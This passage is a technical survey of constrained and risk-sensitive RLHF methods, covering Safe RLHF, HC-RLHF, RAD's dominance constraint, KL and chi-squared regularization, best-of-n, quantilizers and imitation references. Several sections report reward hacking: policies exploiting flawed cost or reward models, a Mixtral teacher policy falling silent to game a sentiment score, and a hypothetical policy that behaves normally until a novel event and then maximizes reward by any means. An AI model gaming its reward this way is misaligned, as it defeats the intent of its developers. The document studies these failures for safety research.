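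Training enforces the cap by subtracting λ times the harm cost c from the reward r. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds the cap and falls while it is below. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a fixed λ the best policy has the same form as the one DPO starts from, with r − λc in place of r, and that this policy's average cost never rises as λ increases. A developer can therefore find the right λ by binary search and use r − λc to choose among a frozen model's responses instead of retraining it.

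The penalty per unit of cost is the same at every level of cost, so very low costs on some responses can offset a very high cost on another. Suppose each policy gives four equally likely responses, with costs of −4, 0, 2 and 6 under the reference policy and −54, −20, 0 and 10 under the learned policy. The average falls from 1 to −16, which satisfies a cap of −10, but the highest cost rises from 6 to 10.

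A cap on the average can still shift much of the distribution in practice. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a widely used dataset of safety preferences, plots the costs of one model's responses before and after this kind of fine-tuning. The distribution moves towards lower costs, although the constraint does not require the upper tail to move.

### A confidence bound on the same average

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets the cap. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds a Seldonian test on held-out prompts and returns the new model only if an upper confidence bound on the model's expected cost is at or below the cap.

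A model whose expected cost is only just below the cap would often fail this test. HC-RLHF therefore trains under a stricter constraint,

(average cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where K depends on the permitted error rate, the batch size and the number of held-out prompts. With an error rate of 10%, batches of 128 responses, 4,000 held-out prompts and the paper's scaling factors, K is about 0.5.

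In 30 trials with 1,000 training examples and a permitted error rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cap. This is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. Another experiment ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five caps. Both methods met caps of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met caps of −9 and −12. The guarantee assumes that the average of the held-out costs is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble those in the test.

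Like SPIBB, HC-RLHF reduces the risk from an unlucky dataset but not the risk of individual bad responses. Suppose 99% of a model's responses have a cost of −2 and the other 1% have a cost of 100. The average cost is −0.98. If 4,000 held-out responses match these frequencies, the upper bound on the average is about −0.77, so the model passes a test that caps the average cost at 0.

### RAD sets a floor on the gains

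In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that the learned policy's costs should be lower than the reference's across the whole distribution. Their method is Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Let Q_L(p) and Q_R(p) be the p-quantiles of cost under the learned and reference policies, respectively. Dominance on cost requires Q_L(p) ≤ Q_R(p) at every p.

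Two totals describe how the distributions differ. The gain G adds up the gaps where the learned policy has the lower cost, and the violation V adds up the gaps where it has the higher cost:

G = ∫₀¹ max(Q_R(p) − Q_L(p), 0) dp,

V = ∫₀¹ max(Q_L(p) − Q_R(p), 0) dp.

RAD maximizes reward, minus the usual KL penalty, subject to G ≥ κ. Chittepu and colleagues set κ to 10 in their experiments.

This constraint does not limit V, so a policy can satisfy it without dominating the reference. The four-response example shows how.

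| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's cost | −4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Learned policy's cost | −54 | −20 | 0 | 10 | −16 |
| Gain | 50 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The gain of 18 is above the floor of 10, but the learned policy's worst response is more harmful than any of the reference's. Most of the gain comes from lower harm scores on responses that were already harmless.

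The constraint is also weaker than a matching cap on the average cost. The average gap between the quantiles equals the difference between the means, so G − V equals the reference's average cost minus the learned policy's. A policy that lowers the average cost by 10 must therefore have a gain of at least 10, but a gain of at least 10 doesn't guarantee that reduction. If the learned policy's worst cost were 80 instead of 10, the gain would still be 18, but the average cost would be 1.5, higher than the reference's.

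To require dominance, a constraint would have to set V to zero. The reference policy would satisfy that constraint, so a developer who also wanted improvement could keep RAD's floor on the gain, G. That floor alone forces a change, because the reference's gain over itself is zero.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost falls by at least κ − V, where V is the violation, so a reduction of the full κ is guaranteed only if V is zero. They say V typically approaches zero as training converges. Their results tables don't show whether V reached zero, because they report G − V, which can be large even when V is not zero.

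### Quantile particles and Sinkhorn smoothing

To estimate the gain, RAD samples responses from both policies, scores them with the cost model and computes N quantiles of each set of costs. Chittepu and colleagues call these quantiles particles. They pool the samples from all processors before computing the quantiles, so that each quantile is estimated from more data.

Pairing the particles in sorted order gives the gain directly, and the same value is the solution of an optimal transport problem, as with AOT. RAD solves a smoothed version of that problem. Matching a learned cost x with a reference cost y has a transport cost of max(y − x, 0), and the method minimizes

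(average transport cost) − χ × (entropy of the matching).

The entropy is higher when each particle spreads its weight over many partners. The number χ sets how much spreading the method allows.

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the solution in three steps:

1. Make a table with one row for each learned particle and one column for each reference particle. Fill each cell with exp(−C/χ), where C is the transport cost of that pair.
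2. Rescale the rows so that each adds up to 1/N, then do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat step 2 until both sets of totals are right. Each cell then holds the weight that the matching gives to that pair.

Suppose the learned costs are 0 and 2, and the reference costs are 1 and 3. The average transport cost is 1 for the sorted matching and 1.5 for the crossed matching. With χ = 1, the algorithm puts 62% of the weight on the sorted matching, and with χ = 0.1 it puts 99.3% there. Chittepu and colleagues use χ = 0.01, which gives the crossed matching almost no weight.

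Smoothing makes the objective differentiable and keeps the matching from jumping when costs change slightly. Exact sorting also provides a derivative wherever the matched quantiles differ, and AOT trains well without smoothing. Smoothing is therefore a convenience and does not affect what the constraint requires.

### From quantiles to a bonus for each response

A quantile belongs to the whole distribution, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. RAD gets one by multiplying two derivatives, the change in the gain when a quantile moves and the change in the quantile when the policy's parameters move. The second derivative is

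∇q = −∇F(q)/f(q),

where F(q) is the probability of a cost at or below q, and f(q) is the density of costs near q. The formula means that a quantile falls when low-cost responses become more likely. The density is unknown, so RAD leaves it out. The training score for a response with cost c is then

(reward with KL penalty) + λ × Σᵢ gᵢ × 1(c ≤ qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the learned policy's i-th quantile, gᵢ is the rate at which the gain grows as qᵢ falls, and 1(c ≤ qᵢ) equals 1 if the cost is at or below qᵢ and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE then makes high-scoring responses more likely. RAD draws two responses to each prompt and uses each one's score as a baseline for the other, which reduces noise.

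Without smoothing, gᵢ is 1/N at quantiles where the learned policy is ahead and zero where it is behind. In the four-response example, the bonuses are therefore:

| Cost of response | −54 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0.75λ | 0.5λ | 0.25λ | 0 |

The quantile where dominance fails adds nothing to any bonus. Training still tends to make the worst response less likely, because every other response gets a bonus. But the bonuses would be the same if the worst response had a cost of 1,000 instead of 10, whereas Safe RLHF would penalize that response a hundred times as much.

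RAD loses this sensitivity when it drops the density, f(q). Costs in the far tail are sparse, so f(q) is small there, and dividing by it would give the tail more weight. If RAD kept the density and the learned policy were ahead at every quantile, each bonus would be proportional to how far the response's cost fell below the highest cost, which is the same incentive as in Safe RLHF. Without the density, the bonus depends only on the response's rank among the learned policy's costs. Using rank makes training less vulnerable to a few extreme scores, but the bonus no longer reflects how extreme they are, which matters in a method for controlling rare disasters.

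The multiplier λ adapts as in Safe RLHF. In the example, the gain exceeds the floor, so λ would fall and training would give more weight to helpfulness, even though the worst cost is still higher than the reference's.

### Quantile weights and spectral risk measures

RAD can give more weight to costly responses. A weight function w(p), which averages 1 over all quantiles, multiplies each gap before RAD adds them up. The weighted gain minus the weighted violation equals the reduction in

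ρ = ∫₀¹ w(p) Q(p) dp,

a weighted average of the cost quantiles. When w never decreases, so that higher costs never get less weight, ρ is a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the mean. Weights of 10 on the costliest tenth and 0 elsewhere give CVaR at that fraction. Between these extremes, a linear spectrum uses w(p) = 2p, and power and exponential spectra rise more steeply towards the top.

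Such weights can partly repair the constraint. If all the weight falls on the most harmful quarter of outcomes, the policy in the example has a weighted gain of zero and fails. But the floor then does little to constrain the rest of the distribution, so average harm could rise while the worst quarter improves.

Full dominance gives control over every spectral risk measure, for the same reason that it protects CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues also attribute this control to weighted dominance, but RAD's floor applies to only one chosen weighting at a time. It lowers the corresponding risk measure by at least κ only if the violation under that weighting is zero.

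### Results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on instruction data and used the result as the reference. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails. They then trained RAD with seven weightings, using three random seeds each, and compared it with Safe RLHF at a cap of −10. The reference's average cost was about 0, so this cap required roughly the same reduction as RAD's floor.

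The cost model classified responses to BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe. For HarmBench, whose adversarial prompts were not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The table shows means and standard deviations across seeds. The second column gives the share of each weighting that falls on the tenth of responses with the highest costs, calculated from the paper's formulas and settings.

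| RAD weighting | Weight on costliest tenth | Safe responses, BeaverTails | HarmBench wins over Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses to Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| Wang | 14% | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Linear | 19% | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Power | 27% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 27% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |
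| Value at risk | 41% | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR | 100% | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |

(The Wang weighting comes from insurance pricing. Value at risk is the cost at a single quantile, here the 90th percentile, and the experiment spreads its weight over nearby quantiles.)

Safe RLHF produced safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference policy. Five RAD variants did better than Safe RLHF on average, but the uniform and value-at-risk variants did worse. So Chittepu and colleagues' statement that RAD consistently produces more safe responses doesn't hold for every weighting. The value-at-risk variant was also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across only three runs.

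The CVaR variant is the clearest evidence that the weights can change the shape of the cost distribution. Compared with Safe RLHF, it had a lower average cost in the costliest tenth of responses but a higher average cost overall, and both differences were several times their standard deviations. Its responses were also somewhat less helpful. The reward model scored Safe RLHF's responses higher than those of the CVaR, value-at-risk and linear variants, and roughly the same as those of the other four variants.

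On HarmBench, the power variant had the most convincing lead, winning 30.4% of comparisons and losing 20.7%, with the rest tied. The exponential variant led by 8 points. The linear, CVaR and value-at-risk variants had leads that were small relative to their spread across seeds, and the uniform and Wang variants narrowly lost. Three seeds are too few to rank the weightings. For instance, the Wang variant's weights are close to uniform, yet it produced more safe responses than the uniform variant, with much less variation, so some of the difference may be luck.

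The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the cause of any improvement is uncertain. RAD used REINFORCE, while Safe RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict rewards. The uniform variant is a useful check because its constraint is equivalent to the cap on average cost when the violation is zero. It showed no advantage over Safe RLHF in either test, which suggests that any benefit came from weighting the tail rather than from comparing distributions as such.

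The BeaverTails results come from the same cost model that guided training, so they may overstate the improvement if the policy learned to exploit that model's errors. Chittepu and colleagues also say they trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's extra terms. This leaves the model's zero point arbitrary, and the share of responses that count as safe depends on where zero falls. Comparing the learned policy's costs with the reference's avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every cost doesn't change the differences between them.

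Neither test checks for dominance over the reference at every quantile. The rise in safe responses from 55% to at least 88% is a large improvement at one threshold, but it doesn't measure how harmful the worst responses are. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini preferred the RAD variants to the reference in 67% to 77% of comparisons and judged the reference less harmful in 11% to 25%. The 25% was for the uniform variant and is more than twice Safe RLHF's 11.5%.

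## How does dominating a reference differ from staying close to it?

RAD combines its dominance constraint on cost with a KL penalty, which most methods for fine-tuning language models also include. The KL penalty limits how far the learned policy's behaviour moves from the reference, whatever the results. Dominance limits only how the measured results can change, so neither restriction is a stricter version of the other.

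The KL divergence of the learned policy π from the reference policy is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the average runs over prompts x and the learned policy's responses y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a policy replaces each of the reference's responses with a paraphrase that scores the same but that the reference never writes. Its KL divergence is infinite, yet it passes a dominance test. Conversely, raising the probability of the worst response from 1% to 2%, at the expense of a response that had 50%, costs only 0.004 nats but breaks dominance.

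### The KL-regularized optimum already dominates

Ordinary RLHF maximizes E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where r is the proxy reward. As the section on AOT explained, the exact solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For a given prompt, the optimum multiplies the reference's probability of each response by a weight, exp(r/β)/Z. These weights average 1 under the reference because the optimum's probabilities must add up to 1. For any threshold z, every response that scores above z has a larger weight than every response that does not, so the average weight of those above z is at least 1. The optimum's probability of scoring above z is the reference's probability times that average, so it is at least as high. The optimum therefore dominates the reference on every prompt, and so also on all prompts pooled together.

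For example, if four equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, then with β = 1 their probabilities become 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. The chance of a reward above 0 rises from 75% to 97%, and the chance of a reward above 2 rises from 25% to 64%.

The proof requires only that the weight never falls as the reward rises, so any method with such a weight produces a policy that dominates the reference on the reward the method uses.

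### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can raise the reward without training by drawing n responses from the reference and keeping the one with the highest score. That score is at or below z only if all n scores are, so its distribution function is F(z)ⁿ, where F is the distribution function of the reference's scores. F(z)ⁿ is never greater than F(z), so best-of-n dominates the reference on every prompt, as Mroueh showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

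If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n multiplies the reference's probability of a response with score r by nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives this weight and compares it with the exponential weight in the KL-regularized optimum. The two are identical if we replace the reward with log F(r) and set β to 1/(n − 1), since exp((n − 1) log F(r)) = F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n is therefore the KL-regularized optimum for a reward that depends only on a response's rank.

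Researchers often give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh proves this is an upper bound under fairly weak conditions. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case where the formula exceeds the true divergence by an unlimited amount. With two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because best-of-n can at most double the better response's probability. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, and it keeps growing with n.

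### When a dominance constraint changes the result

The exact optimum of KL-regularized training already dominates the reference on the reward being optimized, so requiring dominance on that reward adds nothing there. The requirement matters when it covers a second quantity, such as cost. For example, suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and only the last has a cost, which is 5. With β = 1, KL-regularized training raises the probability of the costly response from 33% to 67%, so the learned policy has higher costs than the reference.

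Safe RLHF subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. Its optimal policy dominates the reference on this combined score, but not necessarily on the reward or the cost alone. With λ = 0.1, the costly response in this example still has the highest combined score, and its probability rises to 55%.

Dominance on the training reward can also fail when training is inexact. A neural network learns from a limited sample of responses, and an update that improves its answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another. A developer can check for this by comparing the two policies' scores on a prompt. If the learned policy's scores don't dominate the reference's, and sampling error can't explain the failure, training has not reached the optimum for that prompt.

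A policy can pass the test and still be far from the reference, though. The optimum dominates the reference at every value of β, even if its answers have changed greatly in other ways. As β shrinks towards zero, it puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

### What closeness guarantees about unmeasured outcomes

A response can leak private data, recommend a particular company or contain a subtle error that no reward model scores. Dominance on a score does not limit how often these things happen, but KL divergence does. For any event A, Pinsker's inequality gives

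|π(A) − π_ref(A)| ≤ √(KL/2).

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change in any event's probability to at most 0.1, including events nobody thought to measure. The limit reaches 1 at 2 nats and is about 1.58 at 5 nats. Limits this large give no information because no probability can change by more than 1.

The table applies this to best-of-n, assuming no scores are tied. The last column uses Mroueh's formula for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give the same event.

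| n | KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's limit | Largest actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 3.62 | none | 0.95 |

All four policies dominate the reference on the score.

For rare events, developers can get a tighter limit if they group responses by whether they belong to A. This grouping can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the policy's and the reference's probabilities of A is at most the total. If the reference produces a harmful response 0.1% of the time, a divergence of 0.02 nats lets that rise to about 1.2%, much less than the 10.1% that Pinsker's inequality allows. At 5 nats, however, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event could rise to about 27%. A limit on the divergence guarantees that an event won't happen only if the event has zero probability under the reference.

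The usual KL penalty and these limits both apply to the average divergence over prompts. An average of 0.02 nats over a hundred prompts could come from 2 nats on one prompt and none on the others.

Closeness also limits improvement. Mroueh shows that if the reward under the reference has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean reward can rise by at most σ√(2KL). This limit is 0.2σ at 0.02 nats and about 3.2σ at 5 nats. The mean true reward can't fall by more than this if its tails are equally light, but heavy-tailed errors in the reward can break that condition. So a developer who wants a large gain has to accept a divergence at which Pinsker's inequality gives no protection.

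### Quantilizers

A developer can instead cap the ratio between the learned policy's probability of an action and the reference's. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that does this, the quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). It ranks the reference's actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1) in proportion to the reference's probabilities.

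No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. For any cost c that is never negative, we therefore have

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_reference[c].

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the cost function is unknown. MIRI adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on cost. They also dominate the reference on utility, because the weight they apply to the reference's probabilities is 0 below the utility cutoff and 1/q above it, so it never falls as utility rises.

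The cap on the ratio protects against rare disasters much better than a KL limit of the same size. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. It can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that chance to about 20%. Best-of-n has a similar cap, because a response can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times the reference's.

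The cap covers only a single choice, so a system that quantilizes ten successive choices separately, each with q = 0.1, could make some sequences 10 billion times as likely as they are under the reference. MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and that the method depends heavily on the base distribution, which is the reference here.

The guarantee also fails if the hidden cost can be negative. Suppose the reference takes two actions equally often, one with a hidden cost of 100 and the other with a hidden benefit of 100, so its average cost is zero. If the measured utility favours the harmful action, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it, and its average cost is 100. Carey (2019) proves in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that when the hidden part of the reward is unlimited in both directions, only imitating the demonstrations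 gives any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel and stay upright. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all three tasks, because the ordinary learners exploited the flaw. But they did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than that baseline in the other two tasks, even though one of them, a pinball game, was the only task where the guarantee applied.

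### Other ways to measure distance

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that total variation works badly as an alternative to a KL divergence constraint, even though it directly limits the change in every probability. Under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward. With a limit of 0.1, it can move 10% of its probability to an exploit that the reference would never attempt, for which the KL penalty would be infinite.

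Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so the penalty grows slowly even when the ratio is enormous. They add the chi-squared divergence,

½ E_reference[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²],

which grows with the ratio itself. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-regularized optimum can multiply a response's probability by about exp(R/β). With the extra penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 11.

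The chi-squared penalty also rises as the reward model's scores become less reliable. A reward model trained on the reference's responses is accurate on similar responses. Huang and colleagues show that its average error on the learned policy's responses is at most roughly its error on the reference's responses multiplied by the square root of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence.

The paper's four-action example shows the effect. The preference data happen to omit two rare actions, so the reward model can confuse the best action with a bad one. The table gives the resulting policies for one version of the example with β = 0.1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

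| Action | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | KL only | KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Best | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Mean true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both trained policies dominate the reference on the estimated reward but not on the true reward, because both make the best action rarer. Still, the extra penalty keeps the policy trained with it mostly on the familiar action, and that policy's mean true reward rises instead of collapsing.

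Huang and colleagues train with this penalty using χPO, which changes one line of DPO by replacing the log of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its log. Its guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy whose typical responses the data cover well. The reference is one such policy, so with enough data the learned policy's mean true reward can't be much lower than the reference's. The guarantee applies to the mean rather than to every quantile, and it assumes that human preferences follow the same model as in DPO.

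The experiments trained a model with one billion parameters to summarize posts, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds per setting.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error at DPO's standard setting (first row), but χPO tolerates weak regularization and long training much better. Part of this advantage comes from stronger regularization, since χPO stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence at the same β. The best β also depends on the set-up. AOT and DPO both scored highest at the lowest β that Melnyk and colleagues tried.

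### Closeness to an imitation of a trusted policy

Cohen and colleagues defend KL divergence as a measure of distance but object to the policy it is usually measured from. Developers would like the learned policy to stay close to people they trust. In practice they keep it close to a model that predicts what people would write, which doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the trusted people. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, the model takes it 1% of the time because it can't rule the action out, and the learned policy copies the model exactly. The learned policy then has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person.

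The paper's main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then maximize the reward by any means. No data from before the event can refute this. If the imitator gives this explanation a weight of one in a million, a policy that follows it has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, however long it runs.

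How far a policy must move from the reference to start getting near-maximal reward therefore depends mainly on how simple the reward function and the new event are to describe. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that are still new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The result matters if, as they argue, near-maximal reward on a flawed measure tends to mean bad behaviour.

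They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The learned policy played a teacher in a chat and received reward when a sentiment model rated the student's replies as positive. They capped the KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token chat. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. Silence from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy stayed silent only some of the time.

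GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's transcripts higher in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 89% with the 20-nat policies. In longer chats with the same total budget, silence was about as common as in shorter chats under the 10-nat limit and more common under the 20-nat limit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence over an episode instead of divergence per token.

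A budget of 10 nats would be enough to turn a pattern with a probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the model. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. It was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded. A dominance requirement on the sentiment score would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because silence was how the policy raised that score.

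Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible explanation. With high probability, this is never more than the trusted person's own probability of taking that action. Limiting a policy's KL divergence from the imitator then limits its divergence from the person at least as tightly, and anything the person would never do stays impossible. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. They could not test the proposal, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a language model.

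## Which reference policy should the learned policy have to beat?

Cohen and colleagues objected that developers keep the learned policy close to the wrong model. A dominance requirement can have a similar problem, because it guarantees only that results will be no worse than the reference policy's. Developers could choose from at least five candidates for that policy.

| Reference | What dominance over it would establish | Can developers sample it? | How it can mislead |
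|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that produced the logs | Results are no worse than those on record | The log is already a sample | The log may mix several policies or reflect past conditions |
| Model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning lowered no quantile of the score | Yes, cheaply and on any prompt | Users may never have had that model |
| Deployed system | Replacing it lowers no quantile of the score | Yes, if they include its filters and other components | Its existing failures become the standard |
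| Human demonstrators | The system does at least as well as those people | Only from recordings or by paying people for more | Skill varies, and recordings may cover only easy cases |
| Refusing or doing nothing | Running the system adds no measured harm | Easily for refusal, less so for inaction | The score may ignore the harm of not acting |

The policy that generated the logs, the policy that fine-tuning starts from and the deployed policy can be the same, but often they are different. Suppose half of a log comes from an old version whose return was always 2, and half from the current version, whose return is always 8. A policy whose return is 3 or 8 with equal probability dominates the log but is worse than the current version.

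The model before fine-tuning can be just as misleading as a reference. In the RAD experiments, 55% of the reference's responses were safe, compared with 93% for a model trained with Safe RLHF. A new model with 70% safe responses would beat the reference at that threshold. But if the Safe RLHF model were already in use, switching to the new one would raise the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 30%. The deployed system is the natural reference for a decision about replacement, since users will keep it if the developer does nothing.

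### Weak references and strong ones

A weak reference is easy to dominate, and a policy that dominates it may still fail as badly and as often as the reference does. Suppose the reference returns −100 in 5% of episodes and 5 in the rest. A policy that returns −100 in 5% of episodes and 10 in the rest passes. One that returns −100 in only 1% of episodes and 4.9 in the rest fails the first-order test because it never returns as much as 5, though it passes the second-order test. A developer can prevent frequent disasters by setting an absolute limit, such as at most 2% of episodes, but then the reference fails and perhaps every other policy will too.

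A strong reference causes the opposite problem. If no available policy has a higher mean return than the reference, any policy that dominates it must have the same mean and therefore, as the first section showed, the same distribution of returns.

Requiring dominance over several references at once can make the test impossible to pass. Suppose the deployed system always returns 4 and an earlier version returned 0 or 8 with equal chance. To dominate both, a policy must return at least 4 in the worse half of its outcomes and at least 8 in the better half. Neither reference does this, so the developer can no longer be sure that any known policy will pass.

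### Refusal as the reference

A model that refuses every request is too strong a reference on harm cost and too weak a reference on helpfulness. Suppose harm costs are never negative and every refusal has a cost of zero. Another model can then dominate the refusing model on cost only if it never gives a response with a positive cost, so one harmful response in a billion is enough to fail. If refusals also get the lowest possible helpfulness score, every model dominates the refusing model on helpfulness, even one that answers each question with a random sentence.

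If helpfulness and harm are combined into one return, the result depends on how they are weighted. If the return is helpfulness minus ten times harm, and the reference policy always refuses and scores zero on both, a model passes only if every response's helpfulness score is at least ten times its harm score.

Refusal also looks safer than it is when the scorer ignores the harm of withholding help. If someone asks what to do about an overdose, refusing may be the most harmful response available. Doing nothing can also cause harm in other settings, since an untreated patient may get worse and a moving car still needs steering. The developer then has to measure or simulate the distribution of outcomes from inaction, which may be a very weak reference.

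### Beating each demonstration

Human demonstrations are an attractive reference for tasks that people already do, but some demonstrations are much better than others. Many imitation methods aim to match or exceed the demonstrators' average, so careless demonstrations lower the standard. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) instead try to beat every demonstration.

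Several cost features describe each trajectory (the record of one attempt), such as the time it took and how jerky it was. A trajectory Pareto dominates a demonstration if it is no worse on any feature. Its total cost is then no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weighting of the features, so the developer doesn't need to know the demonstrator's weights, which can even differ between demonstrations.

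Since no single trajectory may beat every demonstration, training minimizes a measure of the shortfall, called subdominance:

Σₖ max(αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + 1, 0),

where ξ is the learned trajectory, ξ̃ is the demonstration, fₖ is the k-th cost feature, and αₖ sets how sensitive the measure is to that feature. The added 1 means that the learned trajectory has to win by a margin of 1/αₖ. Here is an example with both sensitivities set to 1.

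| | Time | Jerkiness | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned trajectory | 4 | 3 | |
| Demonstration A | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Demonstration B | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Demonstration C | 12 | 9 | 0 |

Only B affects training, because the learned trajectory already beats A and C by the required margin. Making C ten times worse would not change training, but it would lead a method that matches averages to aim for a longer time and a jerkier movement.

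The number of demonstrations that still affect training also gives a guarantee about new demonstrations. If 30 out of 200 still affect training, then on average over possible training sets, the learned policy should beat at least 85% of new demonstrations from the same population on every feature.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to 300 targets. The features were the squared position, velocity and acceleration of the cursor along and across the direct line to the target. The learned movements beat 78% of held-out demonstrations on every feature. An older method, which infers a cost function that makes the demonstrations likely, beat 50%.

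Removing the slowest training demonstrations raised the older method's figure to at most 72% but gradually lowered the new method's. A slow attempt can be hard to beat on squared velocity, so removing it does not make the reference harder to beat in every respect. When the researchers also removed slow attempts from the test data, the new method kept its lead at every level of removal.

Beating every demonstration is much stricter than dominance, which requires only that some coupling of learned and demonstrated outcomes make the learned outcome always at least as good. But beating 78% of the demonstrations doesn't establish dominance. Each of the other 22% was better on at least one feature, so someone who cared enough about that feature would prefer the demonstration.

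### Behaviour that the demonstrator would accept

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) justify subdominance differently in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. According to satisficing theory, people facing hard decisions often settle for behaviour that meets some private standard instead of looking for the best. If a demonstration meets its demonstrator's standard, so does any trajectory that is no worse on every feature the demonstrator cares about.

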